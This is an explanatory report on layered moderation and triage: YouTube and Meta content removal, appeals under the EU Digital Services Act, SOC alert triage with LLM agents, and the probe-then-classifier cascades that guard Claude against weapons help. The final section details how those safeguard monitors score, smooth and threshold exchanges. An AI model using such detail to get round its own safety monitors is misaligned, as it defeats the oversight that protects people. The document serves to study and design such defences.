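| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

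The removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatements from Creator Handbook's *YouTube doubled its video moderation last quarter*. YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but Tubefilter's counts show an 87% rise.

Users appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but twice as large a share of the appeals succeeded in the second. The machines' extra removals were therefore probably less accurate, though it is hard to say by how much. The reinstated videos make up 1.4% of all removals in the second quarter, which is roughly a minimum for the error rate. Almost certainly fewer than about half of the 11.4 million removals were mistakes. The error rate would be about half if removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Reviewing a random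 sample of removals would have narrowed the range. The comparison also has no control group, and the pandemic may have changed what people uploaded.

YouTube took steps to make each mistaken removal less harmful. When it removed a video without human review, it didn't give the creator a "strike", a penalty against their channel, unless it was very confident of the violation. It also put extra resources into appeals. In the cost rule, the shortage of reviewers raised the cost of a review (r), and withholding strikes lowered the cost of a wrongful action (F). Both changes reduce the upper limit, so it made sense to automate more. But many videos got a human review only after removal, and only if their creators appealed.

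YouTube began returning work to human reviewers in September 2020. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". He thought people were especially needed for nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers at the time, according to Tubefilter.

### Meta demands more certainty

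In January 2025 Meta moved its thresholds in the opposite direction. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that automatic filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. The filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off that meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta estimated that 10 to 20% of its removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks.

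Requiring more confidence raises the upper limit of the middle tier. Waiting for reports keeps many minor violations out of the tier unless someone complains. This partly restores the reliance on user reports that Meta had criticised in November 2024. Waiting for reports also works badly where everyone who sees a post approves of it, as in some closed groups.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU submitted about 654,000 formal notices of allegedly illegal content, and Meta removed or restricted the content in about 19% of cases. This gives some idea of how accurate user reports are, though ordinary reports take less effort to send than formal notices and may be less accurate.

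Meta's later figures cover wrongful removals and prevalence, which is an estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on the platform. The table gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Accuracy of removals | Prevalence of violent content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% correct | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes halved | About 0.09% |
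| July–September 2025 | More than 90% correct | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 91% correct | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75% by mid-2025. If the US error rate started at 10 to 20%, it would have dropped to 5% or less. The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), show that about one removal in ten was wrong. Either removals outside the US are much less accurate or the two measures count different things. Meta adds that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, but that could still mean almost 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts.

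The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled over the whole period. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and the July–September 2025 rise largely to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which affect how people label the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the most recent rise to real-world events. Most other categories changed little. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI will help measure prevalence in later reports, which will make comparisons harder.

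Removals also fell by more than fixing mistakes can easily explain. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram dropped from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Eliminating every mistake would have cut removals by only 10 to 20%, unless hate-speech decisions were much less accurate than average. The rest of the 54% drop probably came from violations Meta no longer caught and posts it no longer prohibited.

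Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) notes that Meta had loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time. Posts that the new rules allow do not count toward the prevalence of violations, however many people they upset. For this reason, the digital rights group SMEX (2025) argues that the stable figures probably do not reflect what is happening on the platforms. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warns that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence.

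Other critics of Meta had long objected to the automatic removals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused many mistakes. EFF (2025) mentioned reports that the mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. Meta says in its defence that it still looks for illegal content and severe violations, and that the prevalence of violating content has stayed steady in most areas.

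### Reviewers and their work

In mid-2025 about 40,000 people worked on safety and security at Meta, though not all of them reviewed posts. About 4,600 reviewers worldwide handled content that can be judged without knowing a particular language, such as nudity. About 7,900 more covered the EU's official languages on Facebook and Instagram. Nearly two-thirds of these worked in Spanish and Portuguese, on teams that cover those languages worldwide. An older VentureBeat article, *Facebook’s redoubled AI efforts won’t stop the spread of harmful content*, put Facebook's total at about 15,000 reviewers.

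Some languages have very few reviewers. Meta had 635 for German, 135 for Polish and one for Maltese. Poland has 24.5 million monthly Facebook users, or about 180,000 for each Polish-language reviewer, while Germany and Austria together have roughly 58,000 users for each German-language reviewer. A single Maltese-language reviewer cannot cover every shift or give an independent second opinion on their own decisions.

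Meta's EU report doesn't give the number of cases per shift or the time per decision, and its removal counts allow only a rough calculation. In six months, Facebook removed about 4.5 million posts in the EU without automation. Even at five minutes per post, this would occupy only about 400 full-time reviewers. Reviewers must therefore spend much of their time on other work, such as appeals, account checks and reading posts that stay up. A team that planned its staffing from removals alone would hire too few people.

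Public information about how often reviewers agree is just as limited. When Meta measures the accuracy of removals, it may have two people label the same post and a third settle any disagreement. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In a case before the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, two reviewers had wrongly removed a post because they overlooked an exception for reporting on dangerous organisations. Meta could not explain the error because reviewers have to classify the violation but not record their reasons.

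Meta also told the board that it prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent, and that it removes posts under this policy when the intent is unclear. This makes decisions more consistent, but it also means that human review does little to distinguish a journalist from a supporter when the wording is ambiguous, which is one of the main reasons to involve a person.

The work can harm reviewers' health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that Sama, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, has been described as a "sweatshop" over low pay and mistreatment. Meta says its contracts with outside firms require psychological support, including individual and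 group sessions and a 24-hour service.

Automation could spare many people this exposure. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the journalist Charles Arthur as saying that human moderation traumatises people, while AI moderation brings complaints about lost jobs and accountability. Each hour may also become harder for the reviewers who remain, because they get fewer easy cases between the severe ones when a model has removed the harmless posts and the queue puts the most severe first.

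### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users a right to appeal moderation decisions. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these appeals under the supervision of qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. The rule does not cover the first decision, which can be fully automatic. It also does not set a minimum reading time or forbid a model from recommending an answer, so the human contribution could be small. On Facebook and Instagram, the median time to decide an appeal is 0.9 hours.

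Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 show how much automation varies by violation type. The last column compares restored posts with appeals in the same period, although some of the restored posts were appealed earlier.

| Violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Restored, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
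| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Bullying | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
| All violations | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.3 million | 35% |

Human reviewers make most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where the meaning of a post depends heavily on context. Nudity removals are mostly automatic, and appeals against them succeed far more often. This doesn't prove that automatic removal is less accurate, because users may have different reasons to appeal. For example, they may appeal the removal of a holiday photo because it was an obvious mistake, but appeal the removal of a hateful post because they disagree with the rule.

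The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of error. Meta uses the share of automatic actions that it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with German at 18.5% and Italian at 23.1%. The rate for every language is above the overall figure, so that figure must include many actions of other kinds. Facebook closed 105 million EU accounts automatically in the same six months, and most of them were probably fake, so they had no real owners to complain. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing its alarm unit, the thing that counts as one alarm, which here could be a post or an account.

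A low reversal rate can also mean that few people appeal. Meta calls the measure approximate because some mistakes are never reversed and decisions are sometimes reversed for reasons other than a mistake.

TikTok automates even more of its first decisions. In the EU in the second half of 2025, it acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review and later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If those rates apply to all of its 112 million removals, about 2.5 million automatic removals were wrong.

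The European Commission counts 165 million internal appeals across all platforms since the Act took effect, and 30% of them succeeded. Users who lose an appeal can turn to independent dispute bodies. Their rulings do not bind the platforms. Davies (2026) reports that one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies ruled on 491 Facebook cases and reversed Meta's decision in 295 of them, or 60%. Meta said it implemented the ruling in 32% of disputes.

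### Language models replace first-line reviewers

In December 2025 Meta announced that more advanced LLMs would take over much of its human review within a few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company was planning to cut back its use of outside moderation firms soon. By June 2026 LLMs had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

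These are shares of the cases that people used to decide. They exclude the large majority of removals, which were already automatic. The middle tier still exists, but a second model now decides many of its cases.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model replaces the existing system only after consistently outperforming it in tests that compare the model's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But on average, Meta says, its newer systems find 10% more violations than people and make 13% fewer mistakes.

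An average like this can hide poor results in particular languages. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Heer quotes them describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also complained that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Others had told the *Financial Times* that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that the rollout was too fast for the available oversight. Meta rejects the criticism and points out that users can still appeal.

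Outside evidence is limited. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate, but the count covers only cases the group knows about, and more users may have started reporting to it.

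At Meta, people still write the rules, train and test the models, and handle the most complex and consequential cases. They also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police where the law requires them. Meta trains the models on past human decisions, so as people decide fewer ordinary cases, it will have fewer recent examples for teaching the models new slang or for detecting drift in their decisions.

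## Alert triage in security operations centres

Teams in a security operations centre (SOC) watch an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack and decide which alerts to close. If they wrongly close an alert, the attack continues and nobody complains, whereas a user whose post is wrongly removed from a platform can appeal. Some organisations run their own SOC, and others hire a company whose analysts watch many customers' networks at once.

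### From detector to analyst

A SOC receives alerts from many detectors, such as programs that inspect network traffic, look for harmful files on laptops, or watch for unusual sign-ins. A central system collects their alerts and logs. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how software converts the alerts to a common format, removes duplicates, groups alerts that seem to belong to the same attack, and ranks the rest by severity.

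First-line analysts (Tier 1) then work through the ranked list. They close alerts that look harmless and investigate or escalate the rest. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) explains that Tier 1 escalates cases that exceed its responsibility or skill. Tier 2 works out which systems an attacker has reached, and it can block the activity, deactivate an account or escalate again. Large organisations have further tiers for specialised work such as searching for hidden intruders.

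At Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many customers, about nine in ten alerts take 1 to 16 minutes to triage. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that the team had 30 minutes to contain the most urgent attacks and 48 hours for the least urgent, and that it met these limits 87% of the time.

Real attacks are rare even among alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The invented chatbot had the same base rate across all conversations, whereas the SOC figure covers only cases that a detector has already flagged.

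### Wrong alerts and benign triggers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (2022). Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The title comes from one interviewee, who estimated that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and said that analysts still had to look at them. Other estimates differed widely. One survey participant found a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

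According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most of the alerts behind the 99% figure were "benign triggers", where the detector correctly found what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule may flag an outdated and vulnerable version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. Interviewees distinguished benign triggers from false alarms, where no security-related event took place.

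The boundary is not always clear. "Drop table" is a database command that attackers try to run through websites. One SOC's customer sold a piece of furniture with those words in its name, and every sale triggered a database attack alert. The rule matched the right text, but there was no attack, and the analysts could not switch the rule off.

A better rule can prevent a wrong alert, but analysts need to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team puzzled over a surge of unusual network traffic until it learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Analysts at outside companies often know even less about the organisations they monitor. Some customers share few logs and some classify their network diagrams, so the analyst may not have the information needed to assess an alert.

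It helps to record why an alert needed no action. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories for such alerts: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data, and insufficient evidence. The last category is risky because it puts alerts that nobody could explain in the same group as alerts that somebody checked and found harmless.

### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

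Alert fatigue is the loss of speed and judgement that sets in when analysts face too many alerts, most of them harmless. It includes the cry-wolf effect but also comes from volume alone. Ndichu and colleagues propose three ways to measure it: the false positive rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They add that tired analysts skim by severity, rely too much on the tools' severity scores, or suppress whole groups of alerts.

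In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, the participants who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. If analysts working eight-hour shifts had to decide on each alert separately, they would have less than six seconds per alert. Such teams can cope only if software groups or discards most alerts, or if most go unread.

The usual example of a SOC failing to act on a true alert is the 2013 breach at Target, an American retailer. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detector, which flagged the program that attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Kokulu and colleagues say the reason is unknown, but Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alert.

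The detector could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say most SOCs avoid automatic action that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. In the cost rule, such disruption is a high cost of wrongful action (F), which raises the upper limit of the middle tier towards certainty. Avoiding automatic action is reasonable, but it makes the response depend entirely on the reviewers. At Target, two of three safeguards worked, but the breach still succeeded because people ignored an escalation and no automatic response remained.

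Penalties can also lead analysts to escalate too much. Interviewees at outside companies said analysts were afraid to leave anything out of their reports to customers because a miss could make them look incompetent or bring a fine. The customers' staff then have to sort through the doubtful cases.

### Managers and analysts disagree

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed ten managers and eight analysts, and 15 of the 18 said false positives were not a major problem. This seems to contradict Alahmadi and colleagues, possibly because the two groups of participants were answering different questions. People who count a benign trigger as a correct alert will report fewer false positives. All 18 interviewees also adjusted their detection rules by hand. One manager warned that eliminating every false positive was possible only by missing some real attacks.

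Managers and analysts disagreed most about four other problems. The table gives the share of those asked who reported each one.

| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |

One person's answer changes these figures by at least ten percentage points, so they show where opinions differ but not by how much. Some people took part because their manager or analyst had suggested them, which may have made the answers more cautious.

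The disagreement over performance measures affects the middle tier. Managers mostly use quantitative measures, such as tickets per analyst or the average time to close an incident. By these measures, an analyst who spends 16 minutes on one doubtful alert looks less productive than one who closes 16 alerts in a minute each, even if the doubtful alert was a real attack. Automation, the managers' preferred remedy, may then learn from those hasty closures.

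### Learning from past decisions

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies on automating alert triage, published between 2015 and 2026, and graded each by the setting of its test. Only a small subset had evidence from real SOCs. Most used public test data or simulations, which may not show how well a system performs as networks and attackers change.

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, is one of the exceptions. It assumes that analysts will treat a new alert as they treated similar ones. For each type of alert, it calculates the share that analysts recently considered worth investigating:

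investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts decided

The system calculates this rate over the past day, week and month, both for the individual customer and for all customers together. It does the same for each user account or machine named in the alert. It also records how long ago the same type of alert last appeared. A classifier combines these figures into a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely an analyst is to open an investigation. AACT closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the others for review.

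This approach adapts quickly. If analysts find that an attacker has taken over an account, the account's investigation rate jumps, and its next alert moves up the queue within minutes. Developers do not have to retrain the classifier, because only the rates have changed.

Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or about 10,400 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing the closed alerts would have taken 108 analysts working eight-hour shifts. AACT's operators set its threshold according to the share of important alerts they were willing to miss, and the measured share missed was 1.36%. In a data set of 1.2 million Sophos alerts, analysts investigated about 13%. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts warranted investigation, AACT wrongly closed roughly 5,700, or about 30 a day. These errors would make up 0.3% of its closures and average less than one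 a week for each customer.

Analysts can miss an alert and still catch the attack. Sophos investigations contained about five alerts on average, and in all but two cases the events behind the missed alerts had also set off other alerts. Counting each missed alert therefore makes this system look worse than it is, since the loss that matters is an attack whose alerts are all closed.

But the 1.36% measures how often AACT closed an alert that an analyst would have investigated, so it also depends on analysts being right. If AACT and the analysts overlook the same attack, the figure does not change.

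### Agents that search for evidence

AACT never investigates an alert, but newer systems use language models as agents that search the logs before deciding. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for these agents called ALERT-BENCH. The test replays four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a staged attack, through a working SOC system. An agent receives one alert, chooses what to search for, and either dismisses the alert or escalates it. The test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 come from the attack.

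Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest made up to three searches and then decided. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed their own conclusions. The simplest design did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text per alert as the simplest.

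The agents' records revealed three typical failures:

- They took an empty search result as a sign of safety. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
- Self-review did more harm than good. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 correct ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132. They were mostly reinterpreting evidence they already had.
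- They searched no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, though a dismissal is usually final and an analyst will check an escalation.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system, AIDA, to prevent these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. A second agent, which does not see the first one's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the decision, and it may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the investigation is complete enough. If something important is missing, it orders another round of searches.

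The table compares AIDA with the best of the five designs and with two simple rules. The results for the rules and some of the counts are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Attack alerts escalated (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single design | 134 | 1 |
| Escalate if any of the five designs would | 199 | 143 |
| AIDA | 218 | 12 |
| Escalate everything from two web-server rules | 220 | 0 |

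AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, far fewer than the other agents. But the test was narrow, as the last row shows. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated everything from those rules would have beaten every agent. Within a day, an analyst would notice this pattern and a system like AACT would learn it from analysts' decisions, but the agents processed each alert in isolation. The filter would work much less well on a real network, where ordinary visitors also cause web-server errors.

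The test also has a far higher share of attacks than a real SOC. If 0.01% of a million alerts were attacks, AIDA's error rates would produce about 97 correct escalations and 12,000 false ones, a precision below 1%. Second-line analysts would still have about 12,000 cases to read, down from a million.

*CT0* (2026) gives another example of a simple method that beats a model. Its test sorted 1.59 million alerts from similar simulated networks into 47,064 groups and assumed that analysts could review a quarter of the groups. The model's selection included 6.0% of the groups related to attacks. Selecting the groups with the most alerts caught 42.4%, and a random selection would have caught about 25%. The model's input was little more than the alert's text and a rough count, which was not enough to identify whether an alert was unusual for that network.

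### When the standard for escalation changes

A system that matches analysts' decisions today may not match them next month. An alert about an attacker's internet address deserves escalation, but analysts can dismiss the same alert once the firewall blocks that address. A system that still follows the old standard will miss cases analysts now want to see if they have become stricter, or keep sending them cases they no longer care about if they have become more lenient. Either way, its measured accuracy falls although the system has not changed.

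In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tested a system designed for this problem on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC. A language model writes triage instructions, tries them on 100 past alerts, and revises them after mistakes. The system accepts only instructions that catch every alert analysts had escalated from this set. If no instructions pass, all alerts go to people. Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind.

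For three of the four kinds, the instructions still caught every alert that analysts had escalated. For the fourth, alerts about suspicious programs on a computer, recall fell to 0.807, so the system would have closed about 12 of 60 alerts that needed a person. Perfect recall on past alerts did not guarantee perfect recall on later ones. Some of the sets were also small, including one with eight escalated alerts. A system that misses three in ten would still catch all eight about once in 17 tries.

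For alerts about password theft, recall stayed perfect but overall accuracy dropped from 0.907 to 0.537, because the system escalated about 69 of 131 harmless alerts. This is safer than missing real thefts, but it refills the queue that automation was supposed to empty. Chen and colleagues traced the drop to new software. In the later period, 88% of the harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier set. The system correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. The network had changed, though the analysts' standard may not have.

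REFINE starts again from recent alerts after either kind of change, because old examples would tie it to an outdated standard. It does this when its accuracy drops significantly or when a sample of the alerts it has closed contains even one missed threat. The second trigger works only if the people who check the sample recognise the threat.

### Checking the alerts that were closed

A system trained on analysts' triage decisions can learn their mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. At that rate, roughly one in six of the decisions used for training would be wrong, and developers would have no reliable explanations to help them find the errors.

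Random mistakes partly cancel out when the system averages over many decisions, but habitual ones do not. Suppose 40 alerts of one type arrive each month and four are real attacks. Careful analysts investigate those four, a rate of 10%. In a busy month they investigate only one, a rate of 2.5%. If the system closes every alert type with a rate below 5%, it will now close this one. Analysts will no longer see these alerts, so they cannot raise the rate again. AACT combines several rates and would react less abruptly, but it carries the same risk.

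Turcotte and colleagues leave AACT's own closures out of its training data, so that it does not treat its past decisions as correct. They also send analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, with each type of alert equally represented. The analysts' reviews show how often the system is wrong and supply new decisions about types of alert they would otherwise stop seeing.

Equal representation of alert types matters because mistakes may cluster in rare types. Suppose a system closes 10,000 alerts a day across 50 types, and 30 of the closures are wrong, half of them in one type with only 30 alerts. The team can recheck 500 closed alerts. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours, while rechecking all 10,000 would take 833.

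| How the 500 are chosen | Alerts of the rare type checked | Mistakes among them | Chance of finding none of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | 46% |
| Ten of each type | 10 | About 5 | 0.01% |

A random sample would miss the problem on almost half of all days, while sampling ten alerts of each type would almost certainly reveal it. The team must then weight the results by how common each type is. Otherwise it would conclude that about 1% of all closures are wrong, when the true figure is 0.3%.

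Checking a sample cannot reveal a mistake that the checkers also make. A checker who overlooks one mistake in six at random would still find about four of the five in the rare type. But if the analysts habitually close that type, they will do so again during the check, and the measured error rate will be zero. Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on simulated attacks, where the right answers are known, but they assumed that the simulated analysts always decided correctly. That test therefore doesn't show how much a system is affected by errors in the analyst decisions it learns from.

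A better check would be to give part of the sample to experienced analysts who have time to investigate fully and do not know that the system had marked the alerts for closing. The team could also stage harmless attacks on its own network and count how many of the resulting alerts the system closes. The team would then know the right answer in advance, without relying on analysts' past decisions.

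## Probe cascades that guard Claude and Gemini

One SOC gave its analysts 30 minutes to contain the most urgent attacks. But a chatbot finishes most answers in less than a minute, and a reader can use a dangerous instruction as soon as it appears. No human reviewer could read an exchange and decide in that time, so the check has to be automatic. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at Google, which makes Gemini, each published a design for such a check. In both designs, a probe screens everything and a language model checks the doubtful cases.

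### One exchange through Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, by detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Constitutional" refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

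Suppose a student asks Claude why chlorine gas injured soldiers' lungs in the First World War. Claude processes the question and writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, the probe takes the activations from all of Claude's layers, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a score that rises with suspicion and converts to a probability:

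probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, 3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. As with other probes, these percentages may not match how often such exchanges are harmful.

A single word such as "gas" can push the score up for a moment, so the system smooths the scores. During training, it averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −4, the average is −3.25, and the spike has little effect. A passage that scores 2 throughout has an average of 2. In operation, the system uses a running average, which needs only one stored number:

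new average = a × latest logit + (1 − a) × old average

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the average forgets earlier tokens.

If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second-stage classifier while Claude is still working on the answer. This classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, trained for the task. It reads the question and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The system then combines the two scores:

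final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the word "gas" and the talk of injuries give the student's exchange a probe logit of 3. If the classifier gives it −5, a strong rating of harmless, the final logit is −0.6, or about 35%. If the classifier gives it −3, the final logit is 0.3, or about 57%. With an illustrative refusal threshold of 0, the student would get the whole answer in the first case but not in the second. The classifier can therefore overrule the probe, but only if its logit is clearly further from 0 than the probe's.

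The probe's score is still useful after the more accurate language model has scored an exchange, because the two tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat the safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and language model's scores agreed less closely than those of two language models, and that combining them missed fewer harmful answers than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues had a similar result with their probes for high-stakes conversations. Averaging the two scores worked more consistently than replacing the probe's score with the larger model's, and even adding a second model weaker than the probe improved the result.

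Training a probe to score every token is also difficult because each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight that grows with its score. Low-scoring openings hardly count, so the probe can rate them harmless with little penalty. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the most suspicious token, which suits a system where one false alarm can cut off an answer.

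### One refusal in 110 escalations

Anthropic tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores live conversations without controlling them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of every million exchanges:

| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
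| Passed by the probe | 945,000 |
| Escalated and then cleared | 54,500 |
| Escalated and marked for refusal | 500 |

About one in 110 escalations would have ended in refusal. At five minutes a case, reviewing all 55,000 escalated exchanges would take people almost 4,600 hours, or about 570 people working one eight-hour day each. Five people could review the 500 marked for refusal in about a day, but far too late to affect the answers.

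Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Strictly, it is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, so it includes any correct refusals. Because harmful exchanges are rare, the false positive rate still can't be much higher than 0.05%. The figure is a poor guide to precision, however. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught every one, only one in five refusals would be correct, a precision of 20%.

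Anthropic also compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% of its first published system, a drop of 87%. The probe doesn't deserve the credit for most of that. Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates for four systems, including a newer version of the old design:

| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 0.073% |
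| One language model reads every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. The probe's main benefit is that it needs little computing. Anthropic estimates that the whole cascade adds about 1% to computing when it guards Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model.

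### What a false escalation costs

A false alarm in the first stage triggers one run of the second-stage classifier. The user still gets an answer and probably notices nothing. In the cost rule, this false alarm counts as r, the small cost of a review, instead of F, the cost of a wrongful action. If the probe refused every exchange that it now escalates, 55,000 users in a million would lose their answer, compared with 500 now.

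This lets the two stages have different targets. In the earlier cascade of two language models, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold for recall, low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests. They set the second to limit false alarms, so that the second-stage classifier, used alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

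The first threshold also has to be low because the second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If a probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Even with a perfect second stage, the cascade would catch only 98%.

The price of a low threshold is easy to calculate:

cost per exchange = first stage + share escalated × second stage

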